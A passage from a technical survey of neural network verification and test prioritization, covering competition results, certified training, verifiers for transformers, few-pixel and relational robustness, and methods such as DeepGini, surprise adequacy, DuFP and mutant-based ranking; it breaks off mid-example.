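SuperSimple, a 2026 entrant that Konstantin Kaulen wrote as a baseline without branch and bound, gives an idea of where the computation goes. It runs a PGD attack to look for a counterexample, then tries to prove the property with CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if neither works. It ran on the machine without a graphics processor.

SuperSimple settled 1,551 of the 3,373 queries (46%). It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. It also gave 14 incorrect answers. The gap in proofs would be smaller on unfiltered images, because the designers had removed the properties that such a tool proves most easily from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Even so, most of the counterexamples needed little more than an attack, while most of the proofs needed a more elaborate search.

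Checking a network with poor robustness can take little compute, because an attack quickly refutes the property for most images. The images that take the most compute are those on which the attack fails and the bounds are too loose to prove the property.

### ACAS Xu: from days to under two minutes

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, on which Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex, are still part of the competition. The benchmark's 186 queries cover four properties on all 45 networks and six more on a single network each. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some queries never finished. The limit is now 116 seconds per query, chosen so that all 186 fit into six hours. Three verifiers settled every query in 2025, and three did so in 2026.

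Faster computers and better methods have both contributed to this progress. Graphics processors don't explain all of it, since nnenum, one of the three successful tools in 2025, ran on the machine without one.

The same progress doesn't carry over to large image classifiers. When a network has only five inputs, a verifier can divide the input region instead of splitting ReLUs, as PyRAT's developers do for small problems. A CIFAR-100 image has 3,072 input values, far too many for this approach. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* describes networks with more than a few million neurons as a continuing challenge.

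### The cost of a whole test set

A competition benchmark has at most a few hundred images per network, but researchers often report robustness over a full test set. Verifying 10,000 images with a limit of 100 seconds each can take a million seconds, or 11.6 days on one machine. This covers one network and one ε. A larger ε needs new queries, and so does retraining, because the old proofs don't apply to the new weights.

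These 11.6 days are an upper limit, since many queries finish early. Kaulen measured how many do not while preparing the Challenging Certified Training benchmark. The six networks had undergone certified training, which aims to make robustness easier to prove. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images per network. Ladner and colleagues give the results, to which the last column adds the time spent on queries that reached the limit:

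| Images and ε | Network | Accuracy | Proved robust and correct | Queries that ran out of time | Time spent on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 | 7.6 days |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 | 16.6 days |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 | 1.6 days |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 | 1.5 days |
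| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 | 2.7 days |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 | 4.6 days |

The 5% of the 60,000 queries that timed out used 34.7 machine-days and produced no answers. If every query had run to its time limit, verifying each network would have taken 116 days.

The two CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 account for 70% of the timeouts. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* also found that verification took the most computation at this setting, and attributes this to complete methods improving most on incomplete ones there. At the other settings, incomplete methods, which take less computation, often certify most of the images that are provably robust. Verification at a larger ε doesn't always take more computation, at least when the networks have been trained for that ε.

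The unfinished queries can matter when choosing between networks. At 2/255, the wide network is robust and correct on at least 60.28% of the images, and on 74.61% if it is robust on every image that timed out. For the narrower network, the range is 66.04% to 72.62%. Because the ranges overlap, the results don't show which network is more robust.

A user can often shorten verification. The queries are independent, so ten machines finish in about a tenth of the time, although the total computation stays the same. Checking a random sample of 100 images at 100 seconds each takes at most 2.8 hours. This gives an answer for each image checked and an estimate for the whole test set, but no certainty about the remaining images. The premise that verification takes too much computation is therefore weak for a few images or a small network, and much stronger for a developer who wants to check 10,000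 images after every round of training.

### Better splits and more than one verifier

A poor choice of which ReLU to split is especially costly near the start of the search, because the verifier may then repeat much the same work in both halves. Most rules choose quickly, using bounds that the verifier has already calculated. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, instead try out several splits before committing to one:

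1. A cheap rule selects a few candidates among the unstable ReLUs, ten of them in the tests with the verifier Marabou.
2. The verifier splits each candidate provisionally, then splits another ReLU in each half and recalculates the bounds.
3. It scores the candidates by the progress they bring and makes the best one the actual split.

Marabou measures a split's progress by how many other ReLUs stop being unstable. If a split stabilizes *a* of them in one half and *b* in the other, its score is *ab*/(*a* + *b* + 1). A split that stabilizes nine and one scores 0.8, while a split that stabilizes five in each half scores 2.3. The rule favors the balanced split because the total work depends on both halves, and the half with only one stabilized ReLU would remain hard.

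The trial splits can also yield facts that hold for the whole problem. For example, if the input of some ReLU is at least 0.1 in one half and at least 0.3 in the other, it is at least 0.1 everywhere, so the verifier never needs to split that ReLU. Davis and colleagues use such facts in Marabou but not in α,β-CROWN, where tighter bounds on a ReLU's input sometimes loosen later bounds.

These trials take time, so the method applies them only near the start of the search, where a good choice saves the most. Davis and colleagues report consistent speed-ups in both verifiers and up to 57% more settled queries, but the worst-case running time is still exponential. When the number of cases doubles with every unstable ReLU, a verifier that is twice as fast can handle only one more unstable ReLU in the same time.

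Using a second verifier can also help, since the tools have different strengths. In 2026, nnenum settled 183 of the 186 ACAS Xu queries and SuperSimple only 92, but on the CORA benchmark SuperSimple settled 147 of 180 and nnenum 22. Which tool is faster can also vary within a benchmark. nnenum took 1.0 second on one ACAS Xu query and 61.5 seconds on another, while α,β-CROWN took 2.4 and 2.3 seconds on the same two queries. Running both at once and stopping when either finishes requires two machines, but avoids the long wait on the second query.

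The benefit is harder to judge where one tool leads throughout. On CIFAR-100 in 2026, α,β-CROWN settled 160 queries and the runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 158. Those totals don't show whether Vibecheck settled any of the 40 that α,β-CROWN left open. Vibecheck is evidence that building a verifier has become easier. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and it settled 3,108 queries across the regular track, 56 fewer than the winner.

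## Which networks and properties verifiers can handle

Rahman and Eisty objected that verifiers may be unable to read a user's network or express the property the user wants to check. The first objection is now weaker because the leading verifiers accept most common types of layer. The main obstacles are network size and access to the weights. Verifiers can also check many properties besides local robustness, but some properties, such as whether a classifier can handle every rewording of a sentence, have no agreed formula to give a verifier.

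### Layer types and network sizes

Verifiers can now handle much larger networks than the 300-ReLU ones on which Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex. The table lists 11 of the 25 benchmarks in the 2025 competition, with sizes from Kaulen and colleagues. These sizes were the same in 2026.

| Benchmark | Task | Layers and functions | Parameters | Input values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | sentence classification | fully connected, ReLU | 4,000 | 30 |
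| ACAS Xu | collision avoidance | fully connected, ReLU | 13,000 | 5 |
| ViT | image classification | vision transformer with softmax | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| ml4acopf | power-grid control | ReLU, sigmoid, sine and cosine | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 |
| CORA | image classification | fully connected, ReLU | 575,000–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 |
| Traffic signs | image classification | convolutional, sign function | 905,000–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 |
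| CIFAR-100 | image classification | convolutional, residual | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| TinyImageNet | image classification | convolutional, residual | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| TLL | synthetic test | fully connected, ReLU | 17,000–67 million | 2 |
| cGAN | image generation | convolutional, vision transformer | 500,000–68 million | 5 |
| VGG-16 | image classification | convolutional, max pooling | 138 million | 150,528 |

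Some of these layers are easy for a verifier to support. A convolutional layer applies one small set of weights to every patch of an image, and a residual connection adds a layer's input to its output. Both operations are linear, so CROWN's bounds lose no precision on them. Sigmoid, sine and softmax are curved, so a verifier needs separate bounding lines for each.

Verifiers differ in how many benchmarks they cover. Ladner and colleagues count 24 each for α,β-CROWN and PyRAT in 2026, but 11 for Bright, a new verifier that supports only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks.

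A verifier can also accept a network without proving anything about it. The traffic-sign networks round many of their internal values to +1 or −1. In 2026, three verifiers found counterexamples for these networks, but no tool proved any property. The lack of proofs is largely due to the networks' weak robustness, since at least 36 of the 45 properties were false.

Designers often simplify networks before submitting them. One team wanted to include a database index in which a first network chooses which of several others runs next. Verifiers could not handle that choice, so the team trained one larger network to replace them all. Another team kept the output format of YOLOv2, an object detector, but replaced most of the network with a much smaller one. The table therefore shows the networks verifiers accept after such changes, which can be simpler than the ones engineers deploy.

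### Small vision transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind language models, are harder to verify. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each as a list of numbers. Its attention layers compare the patches by multiplying their lists together, turn the results into weights with softmax, and use the weights to mix information from different patches.

The multiplication is hard to bound tightly because both factors depend on the image. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and the network multiplies it by itself. The product lies between 0 and 1, but interval bounds give −1 to 1 because they are computed as if the two factors could differ. Linear relaxation reduces such errors but doesn't remove them, and the softmax introduces further error.

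The α,β-CROWN team built the competition's ViT benchmark with these difficulties in mind. One network has two layers and cuts each CIFAR-10 image into four patches, and the other has three layers and uses 16 patches. ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer, has 12 layers and 86 million parameters, over a thousand times the parameter count of either network. The team also replaced layer normalization, which rescales values by their own average and spread and so depends on the image. The replacement, batch normalization, is linear after training because it then rescales by constants.

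The two networks in the ViT benchmark classify only 59.78% and 62.21% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Although each query lets each colour value change by only 1/255, or one brightness level, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 properties in 2026. A verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200. No tool found a counterexample to any of them, but the designers warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers, because they had removed most images with adversarial examples. Ladner and colleagues also recorded ten incorrect answers or missing counterexamples from ACT on other benchmarks. ACT's ViT result needs an independent check before anyone relies on it.

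### Why parameter counts mislead

VGG-16, an image classifier for ImageNet, has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger ViT network, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties in 2026. Part of the reason is the size of the input region. Some queries let only one pixel change, while others let all 150,528 colour values change. The designer chose the pixels at random in advance, so a one-pixel query covers changes to that pixel only. Such a proof is much weaker than one about the whole image, and the 18 results do not show that verifiers can handle large changes to VGG-16's input.

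A small region helps because it leaves fewer ReLUs unstable. The example network from earlier, h(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), shows the effect at x = 0.25:

- With ε = 0.1, x stays between 0.15 and 0.35. The first ReLU is always active and the second always inactive, so the network is linear there and needs no splits.
- With ε = 0.3, x ranges from −0.05 to 0.55. Both ReLUs are now unstable.

In a large network, widening the input region can turn a query that needs no splits into one with thousands of unstable ReLUs, even though the weights stay the same.

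The number of inputs also matters. The largest TLL network has 67 million parameters, many of them zero, but only two inputs, so verifiers can divide the input region, as they can with ACAS Xu. Several tools settled all 32 queries in the TLL benchmark.

Training also affects how hard a network is to verify. The CORA benchmark contains networks with the same architecture, seven layers of 250 ReLUs, trained in three ways on each of three image collections. Two of the training methods are meant to make the networks easier to verify. The networks being compared have the same number of parameters, so parameter count cannot predict which are easier to verify.

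### What certified training costs in accuracy

Interval bound propagation (IBP), the basic form of certified training, calculates interval bounds for the whole ε-region around each training image. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the error in the worst case, where the correct class has the lowest score the bounds allow and the other classes have the highest. The network learns weights that keep the intervals narrow.

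Interval bounds are loose, so training on them alone makes the network too cautious. MTL-IBP, the method behind the competition's certified-training benchmark, mixes two measures of error:

(1 − w) × error on an adversarial example + w × error under interval bounds

The first term comes from an attack. A larger w makes proofs easier but usually lowers accuracy on unchanged images.

Ordinary training on CIFAR-10 can give an accuracy well above 90%, though often with other architectures. The competition's CNN-7 networks are at least 6 percentage points less accurate than that when trained for ε = 2/255, and more than 30 points less accurate when trained for ε = 8/255.

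Newer methods also train the network to imitate another that has already learned to resist attacks. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) presents one such method, CC-Dist, and reports that the method adds noticeable computation to training or verification. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compares CC-Dist with its own method, AD-CERT. On average, CC-Dist was 1.69 percentage points more accurate on unchanged images, but its certified accuracy, the share of images proved robust and correct, was 3.52 points lower. Developers still have to trade accuracy on unchanged images against certified accuracy.

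For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best results come from a different approach, which limits how fast the network's scores can change. If the top class's lead cannot shrink by more than K per unit of distance, a lead larger than K × ε guarantees that the prediction stays the same within distance ε of the input. The proof requires only this comparison, with no search.

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* found that earlier studies had substantially overestimated performance by tuning their settings on the same images they used for the final evaluation. It showed this with experiments that used separate images for tuning.

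Only those who train the network can use certified training. A tester who receives a finished classifier can ask for a retrained version, but a proof about that version does not apply to the original.

### Attempts on language models

In the safeNLP text benchmark, a language model called Sentence-BERT first turns sentences into lists of numbers. Verifiers analyse only a separate network that receives 30 numbers, passes them through 128 ReLUs and outputs two scores. This network has 4,226 parameters, and a proof about it does not cover any of Sentence-BERT's computation.

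A model that generates text is much harder to verify, partly because it has billions of parameters. It also runs again for each new token (a word or part of one), taking its own earlier output as input. Its safety depends on what the whole answer means, which a user cannot express as a comparison between two scores.

*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) and *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) address transformers, and Ladner and colleagues list ZonoGPT, a 2026 project by NeuralSAT's developers on GPT models. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) uses model checking, which explores a system's possible states step by step. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) concerns limits on probabilities rather than proofs that cover every case.

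*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes a more theoretical approach, which would match types of transformer with simpler machines whose abilities mathematicians already understand, and use those machines to predict what a given architecture can and cannot do. The objection that verification covers few networks still applies to language models. The 2026 competition had no benchmark on generated text.

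### Properties that fit the standard format

The competition's format describes a counterexample by limits on the inputs and linear inequalities on the outputs, joined by "and" and "or". It can express much more than robustness. One benchmark, from Collins Aerospace, has networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts. Some of its properties require the estimate to stay within a given range whenever the sensor readings are within certain limits. Others require monotonicity, meaning that the estimate must move in the expected direction when a reading changes. The cersyve benchmark checks safety conditions for control systems over every allowed state, not just near a few examples, which is feasible partly because its systems have only two to six state variables.

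Users can express more complicated properties by adding layers to the network. The power-grid benchmark checks whether a proposed solution breaks physical limits, which requires sines and cosines. The older format lacked these functions, so the designers built the calculation into the network and had the verifier bound the result. Another benchmark puts an image generator that slants digits by varying amounts in front of an MNIST classifier, and the verifier checks the classifier over a range of generator settings. This tests a realistic change that alters many pixels by more than a small ε, but the proof covers only the slanted images that the generator can produce.

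The VNN-LIB 2.0 format, introduced in 2026, supports nonlinear operations and properties that involve several networks. One new benchmark tests the ACAS Xu networks for monotonicity, and four verifiers refuted all 50 of its properties.

Verifiers still have difficulty with networks that control a system over time. A network that steers a vehicle changes the vehicle's position, which changes the network's next input. To prove, for example, that every possible path reaches a goal and avoids obstacles, a verifier has to follow the network and the vehicle's physics through many steps, and the errors in its bounds can build up. According to Akinwande and colleagues, the best current tools still cannot handle the network sizes and nonlinear physics of real autonomous systems.

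### Changes to a few pixels

Verifiers usually describe an input region with a separate range of values for each pixel. This does not fit a limit on the number of changed pixels (the L₀ norm), such as letting an attacker change any five pixels to any value. Any pixel could be one of the five, so every pixel's range would have to allow all values, and the region would include every possible image.

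A verifier could instead check each set of five pixels separately, but a 28 × 28 image has about 2.4 × 10¹² such sets. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier that proves robustness for many sets at once.

Consider an image with four pixels, A to D, of which an attacker may change two. A linear lower bound gives the correct class a lead of 0.65, and changing the pixels can reduce this bound by at most 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 respectively. FocusBranch's reasoning would go as follows:

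1. The two most damaging pixels reduce the lead by 0.7, which is more than 0.65. The bound does not prove robustness, so the verifier divides the pairs into groups.
2. Any pair that includes C reduces the lead by at most 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. All these pairs are safe.
3. Any pair that includes D reduces it by at most 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. These are safe too.
4. Only the pair A and B remains. An exact solver either finds an adversarial example that changes those two pixels or proves that none exists.

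The real verifier also recalculates the linear bound for each group, which can tighten the bound. It first checks a sample of groups to estimate which way of dividing them will be fastest.

Deng and colleagues tested FocusBranch on 13 classifiers for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. When up to five pixels could change, it verified 87.2% of the candidate cases on fully connected networks and 85.9% on convolutional ones. The strongest earlier tool verified 42.5% and 61.4%. Verifiers can therefore handle robustness to a few changed pixels on small images, although the number of possible sets of changed pixels grows quickly with image size and the number of changes allowed.

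### Robustness for pairs of inputs

Local robustness means that the predicted class stays the same around one known image. No useful classifier can have this property around every possible input. As an image of a 3 is gradually changed into an image of a 7, the prediction has to switch at some point, and two almost identical images on either side of that point get different classes.

Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, use a definition of global robustness that avoids this problem. It limits the change in a score s instead of forbidding a change of class:

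for all x and x′ in a region Ω with d(x, x′) ≤ ε: |s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ δ

Both inputs can now vary, so the verifier has to compare two runs of the network. Analysing the runs separately ignores how close the two inputs are. In the example network h, the output lies between 0 and 0.5 for every x from −1 to 1, so two separate analyses would allow the outputs to differ by 0.5 even when the inputs are only 0.1 apart.

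RaVeN, an earlier verifier, tracks the differences directly. If the two inputs of a ReLU differ by d, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1, RaVeN uses these limits:

0.5d − 0.05 ≤ difference between the outputs ≤ 0.5d + 0.05

Applying the upper limit to the first ReLU in h and the lower limit to the second shows that the two outputs of h differ by at most 0.1, and this bound is exact. The limits are still loose for a single ReLU. When d = 0, its two inputs are equal, so its outputs must be equal too, but the limits allow them to differ by 0.05.

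SABRE, Fukuda and colleagues' verifier, removes this error by splitting on the sign of d. The output difference lies between 0 and d when d is positive, and between d and 0 when d is negative. In both cases, the difference is zero at d = 0.

On 817 problems, RaVeN proved 115 properties and SABRE proved another 204, or 39% in total. The networks had 305 to 9,518 neurons, and the time limits ranged from seven minutes to two hours. Splitting on differences, as SABRE does, did not always work best. On CIFAR-10, SABRE proved 23 additional properties, while two versions that split the ReLUs of the separate runs proved 28 and 31.

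Most of these "global" robustness tests covered only a limited set of inputs. Only the ACAS Xu problems used operating ranges from the original benchmark. For image classifiers, Ω was a small box around one image, with changes of at most 12/256 per pixel. A proof there covers all sufficiently close pairs inside the box but not pairs around other images, so these results are far from establishing robustness over all possible photographs.

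### Rewording without a change of meaning

For images, ε at least gives researchers a common formula for a small change, but text has no equivalent. Replacing one letter can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewrite can preserve it.

The safeNLP benchmark shows how researchers work around this. One of its two classifiers identifies questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical queries. The designers build each property in four steps:

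1. They take a sentence and create variants by changing characters and words, and by having a language model called Vicuna rephrase it.
2. Sentence-BERT turns the original and the variants into lists of numbers.
3. The designers draw the smallest box that contains all the lists for the variants.
4. The verifier checks whether the classifier gives the correct class everywhere in the box.

The box is precise, but it only approximates "the same meaning". It can contain points that match no sentence, or a sentence that means something else, and it may leave out other rewordings. In 2026, α,β-CROWN refuted 662 of the 1,080 properties, but each counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that may not match anything a person could type. It proved the other 418, but those proofs don't apply to rewordings outside the box.

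The designers also found that earlier studies had combined variants, language models and training methods in different ways, which made their results hard to compare. Researchers first have to agree on which rewordings should count and then find a region that represents them well, and a faster verifier would not solve either problem.

### The need for the weights

Every proof method described so far needs the network's weights, which competition tools read from a file containing the complete network. If a company offers its model only through an online interface, outside users do not have that file and cannot run the verifier on the model, even if the model is small and the property is simple.

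A verifier needs access to the network's weights. Repeated testing through the interface cannot prove robustness, because another network could give the same answers to every test and still misclassify an untested input.

SobolBox, a competition entrant, uses only a network's inputs and outputs. It spreads test points across the input region, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports a property as true if the outputs it finds stay within the required limits. Its developer calls these reports "high-confidence but unsound". In 2025, SobolBox reported 1,122 properties as true. Kaulen and colleagues counted 55 incorrect answers from it in total, or 437 when they allowed counterexamples a rounding tolerance of one millionth.

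When a model is available only through a closed interface, outside testers cannot verify it, though they can often rank inputs because many ranking methods need only the model's outputs. The model's owner can run a verifier privately and publish the result, but outsiders have to trust the owner's account of which network and property the proof covers.

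## How test prioritization ranks adversarial inputs

A ranking method only reorders a fixed pool of inputs, so it can work on models that a verifier cannot analyse. Most methods score each input and sort by the score. The scores use information ranging from the network's output probabilities to its training data, and nearly all require running the network on every input in the pool. If an adversarial input's label is known, that run already shows whether the network fails on it, so ranking saves much less than it does for unlabelled photographs.

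### The order of a fixed pool

Feng and colleagues define prioritization as follows. Given a pool of tests T and a function f that gives every ordering of T a value, find an ordering T′ such that

f(T′) ≥ f(T″) for every other ordering T″

When the goal is to find failures early, f is usually APFD. Testers cannot compute APFD in advance, so a ranking method sorts inputs by a measurable property that correlates with failure.

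A related task, test selection, keeps a limited number of inputs and discards the rest. Li and colleagues point out that a tester can turn any ordering into a selection by taking its top entries, but that a selection may miss some failures.

The definition limits the search to the pool. Suppose a pool contains one altered version of each of 10,000 handwritten digits, all within ε = 0.03 of the originals. The network may classify the altered version of one 7 correctly and still misclassify another image within 0.03 of the original 7. A perfect ranking would still place the altered 7 among the correctly classified images, because the misclassified image is not in the pool. An attack or a verifier would search the region around the original 7. Some ranking methods also create variations of an input, but only to decide where to rank it.

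### Scores from output probabilities

DeepGini, the method that Feng and colleagues introduced, uses only the probabilities p₁, …, p_N that softmax gives to the N classes:

score = 1 − (p₁² + … + p_N²)

Imagine drawing a class at random according to these probabilities, then drawing again. The sum of squares is the chance that both draws give the same class, and the score is the chance that they differ. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, 1 − 1/N, when all classes are equal. Feng and colleagues illustrate it with four tests and three classes:

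| Test | Output probabilities | Sum of squares | Score | Place in the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 2 |
| B | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 4 |
| C | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 3 |
| D | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1 |

The order is therefore D, A, C, B. D's predicted class has a probability of 0.4, so if the probabilities were accurate, D would have a 60% chance of being a failure, not the 64% that its score of 0.64 might suggest.

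*Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) compares DeepGini with three other scores computed from the same probabilities: 1 minus the highest probability, 1 minus the gap between the two highest probabilities, and entropy, which, like DeepGini, rises as the probability spreads over more classes. All three rank the four tests above in the same order as DeepGini. With only two classes, the four scores always give the same ranking, because each rises as the two probabilities approach 0.5.

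With three or more classes, the gap score and DeepGini can rank outputs differently. The gap score ranks (0.5, 0.5, 0) ahead of (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) because the first output's top two classes have equal probability. DeepGini reverses this order, with scores of 0.5 and 0.625, because the second output spreads its probability more widely.

These scores cannot detect an error when the network gives the wrong class a high probability. In *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks*, Byun, Sharma and colleagues (2019) give the example of an altered ostrich image that a network classifies as a panda with 99% probability. DeepGini would put that image near the end of its ranking. DeepGini does better on attacks that stop as soon as the predicted class changes. Weiss and Tonella explain that these attacks tend to leave the original class with a relatively high probability, so the output looks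 uncertain.

Monte Carlo dropout measures a network's uncertainty by comparing its outputs over repeated runs on the same image. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random neurons. If a tester leaves it on during testing, the outputs vary between runs, and a wide spread indicates uncertainty. Byun and colleagues used 10 or 100 runs per image, and Weiss and Tonella used 200. The method also works for networks that predict a number instead of a class, but the network must have dropout layers that the tester can switch on.

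### Neuron coverage

In ordinary software testing, many prioritization methods run first the tests that cover the most code, on the assumption that this finds faults sooner. Neuron coverage applies the idea to networks. Feng and colleagues describe several ways to decide what a test covers:

- Neuron activation coverage counts the neurons whose output exceeds a chosen value.
- k-multisection coverage takes the range of outputs that each neuron had during training, divides it into k sections and counts the sections that the tests reach.
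- Neuron boundary coverage counts outputs below or above that range.
- Top-k coverage counts the neurons that are among the k most active in their layer.

A tester can rank tests by neuron coverage in two ways. Suppose test A activates neurons 1 to 4, test B activates neurons 1 to 3, and test C activates neurons 5 and 6. The "total" method sorts tests by the number of neurons each one covers, which gives A, B, C. The "additional" method picks, at each step, the test that covers the most neurons not yet covered. After A, test B adds no new neurons and C adds two, so the order is A, C, B.

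The total and additional methods both have trouble separating failures from other inputs. Under top-k coverage, every test covers the same number of neurons, so the total method cannot rank them. The additional method soon runs out of neurons to add. For one MNIST network, Feng and colleagues reached the maximum activation coverage with 22 of 10,000 tests, after which the additional method fell back on the total method for the other 9,978. The additional method is also slow on large pools because it updates the coverage of all the remaining tests after each choice. With m neurons and n tests, the work grows as m × n².

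The more basic problem is that coverage describes a set of tests. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) object in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* that it gives little information about individual inputs. Some images activate many neurons because of what they show, and the definition of coverage doesn't link this to errors. Measuring coverage also requires the outputs of the hidden neurons, which an online interface normally doesn't provide.

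### Surprise relative to the training data

Kim and colleagues proposed scoring individual inputs by how much the network's internal response differs from its responses to the training data. They run the network on an image and record its neurons' outputs as a list, called the activation trace. They then compare this trace with those of the training images in one of two ways.

The likelihood-based score estimates how rare a new trace is compared with the training traces. The method places a small bell curve at each training trace and averages the curves' heights at the new trace to estimate the density there. The score is the negative logarithm of that density, so a rare trace gets a high score. To keep the calculation manageable, Kim and colleagues use a single layer and ignore neurons whose output hardly varies.

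The distance-based score works for classifiers only. Suppose the network classifies a new image as a 7:

1. Find the closest training trace that the network also classifies as a 7. Call the distance a.
2. Starting from that training trace, find the closest one that the network puts in a different class. Call this distance b.
3. The score is a/b.

An image with a = 2 and b = 8 scores 0.25. Another image with a = 6 and b = 8 scores 0.75 and ranks ahead of it. In the network's internal space, the second image is further from the known 7s (a), while the distance from those 7s to another class (b) is the same.

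Kim and colleagues wanted tests to cover a range of surprise values, rather than simply running the most surprising images first, because an extremely surprising input may be irrelevant, such as a traffic sign given to an animal classifier. Byun and colleagues ranked inputs by surprise, with the most surprising first, reasoning that training has prepared the network least for them.

The score requires both the hidden outputs and the training data, and it can take a lot of computation. Ranking 10,000 MNIST images by distance means comparing each with 60,000 training traces, or 600 million comparisons. Weiss and Tonella reduce the number of comparisons by using only a sample of the training images or by replacing the individual traces with their average and spread.

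### Mutants of images and networks

In software testing, a mutant is a copy of a program with a small deliberate change. The same idea can be used to score an image by how often slight changes to it or to the neural network's weights alter the predicted class. If the class changes often, the image is probably close to a boundary between classes, and the original prediction is less reliable.

According to Rahman and Eisty, PRIMA mutates both the images and the network to identify inputs that the network is likely to misclassify. Mutating the network requires access to its weights. Running all the mutants also takes a lot of computation. With 100 altered versions of each image and 100 mutants of the network, for example, a pool of 10,000 images would need two million runs.

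When PRIMA mutates an image, it changes the input and checks the network's answer, as an attack does. But PRIMA uses the changes to estimate whether the network misclassifies the original image, while an attack looks for an altered image that the network misclassifies. *CertPri* (Zheng, Chen and Jin, 2023) ranks inputs by the cost of moving them in feature space.

### DuFP and the density of nearby training images

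*When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li et al., 2026) presents DuFP, which combines two signs of a likely failure. An image may lie between two classes, or far from the training images of every class. Output probabilities often don't reveal the second sign, because a network can assign a high probability to a class even when the input is unlike anything in its training data.

DuFP works with features, the list of numbers that the network's second-to-last layer produces. It scales each list to length 1 and proceeds as follows:

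1. It computes the features of all training images and groups them by their correct labels.
2. For a test image and a class, it measures the distance r within which a fixed small share of that class's training images lies. For ten classes of 6,000 images each, the default setting uses roughly the seventh-nearest image of the class. A short distance means that the class is dense around the test image.
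3. It calculates an ambiguity score, which compares the predicted class with its strongest rival.
4. It calculates an atypicality score, which depends on the predicted class alone.
5. It combines the two scores and sorts the pool.

With d features and n training images per class, the ambiguity score is

(r_predicted / r_rival)ᵈ × (n_rival / n_predicted)

A score above 1 means that the rival class is more probable than the predicted class, judging by the training images. The atypicality score is the inverse of the predicted class's density, so it is proportional to (r_predicted)ᵈ.

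A simplified case with two features and two classes of equal size shows why DuFP needs both. The network classifies two images as 7s, and the rival class is 1:

| | Distance to the 7s | Distance to the 1s | Ambiguity | Atypicality, relative to the first image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Second image | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 25 |

Both images have the same ambiguity score because each is twice as far from the 1s as from the 7s. But the second image is much less like the training 7s, so DuFP ranks it first.

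Before combining the scores, DuFP takes their logarithms and rescales each type of score to run from 0 to 1 over the pool. The default weights are 80% for ambiguity and 20% for atypicality. Li and colleagues chose them using labelled images held back from the training data, and the same procedure gave atypicality a weight of only 1% on a dataset with 100 classes. Because the rescaling depends on the highest and lowest scores in the pool, adding new images can change the order of two already there.

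DuFP requires the features, the training images and their labels. The tester needs to compute the training features only once per network and can then use them to rank any number of pools.

### Rahman and Eisty's imitation network

To rank inputs for models that reveal only the predicted class, Rahman and Eisty build a small network that imitates the model under test, then create mutants of the imitation. Since they train the imitation themselves, they have full access to its weights.

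1. **Collect answers.** They run the model under test on a set of starting images and on a separate validation set. The model's answers serve as the labels, so the images don't need correct ones.
2. **Train the imitation.** The imitation is LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. They train it on the starting images and measure how often it agrees with the model on the validation set.
3. **Find disagreements.** They calculate which pixel changes affect the imitation's output most and use them to create new images. Where the two networks disagree on a new image, they add it to the training set with the model's answer, then train again. They stop when agreement is high enough or no longer improves.
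4. **Make mutants.** They change copies of the imitation by adding noise to weights, inverting the outputs of neurons or swapping neurons. They rejected a fourth change, shuffling weights, because the resulting mutants behaved almost exactly like the original.
5. **Set a baseline.** They run 100 mutants on the validation images and record how often a mutant's answer differs from the imitation's. This is the rate to expect for ordinary images.
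6. **Score the pool.** They run the mutants on each adversarial image and count the changed answers. An image with many changes goes towards the front.

Rahman and Eisty use a sequential probability ratio test, which checks the evidence after each observation and stops once the evidence is strong enough. This avoids wasting computation by running every mutant on every image when the result is clear early.

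Suppose mutants change their answer on 10% of ordinary images. With a margin of 5 percentage points, the usual form of the test compares two explanations for an adversarial image, a change rate of 5% and one of 15%. It keeps the ratio of their likelihoods, starting at 1:

- A mutant that changes its answer multiplies the ratio by 0.05/0.15, or one third.
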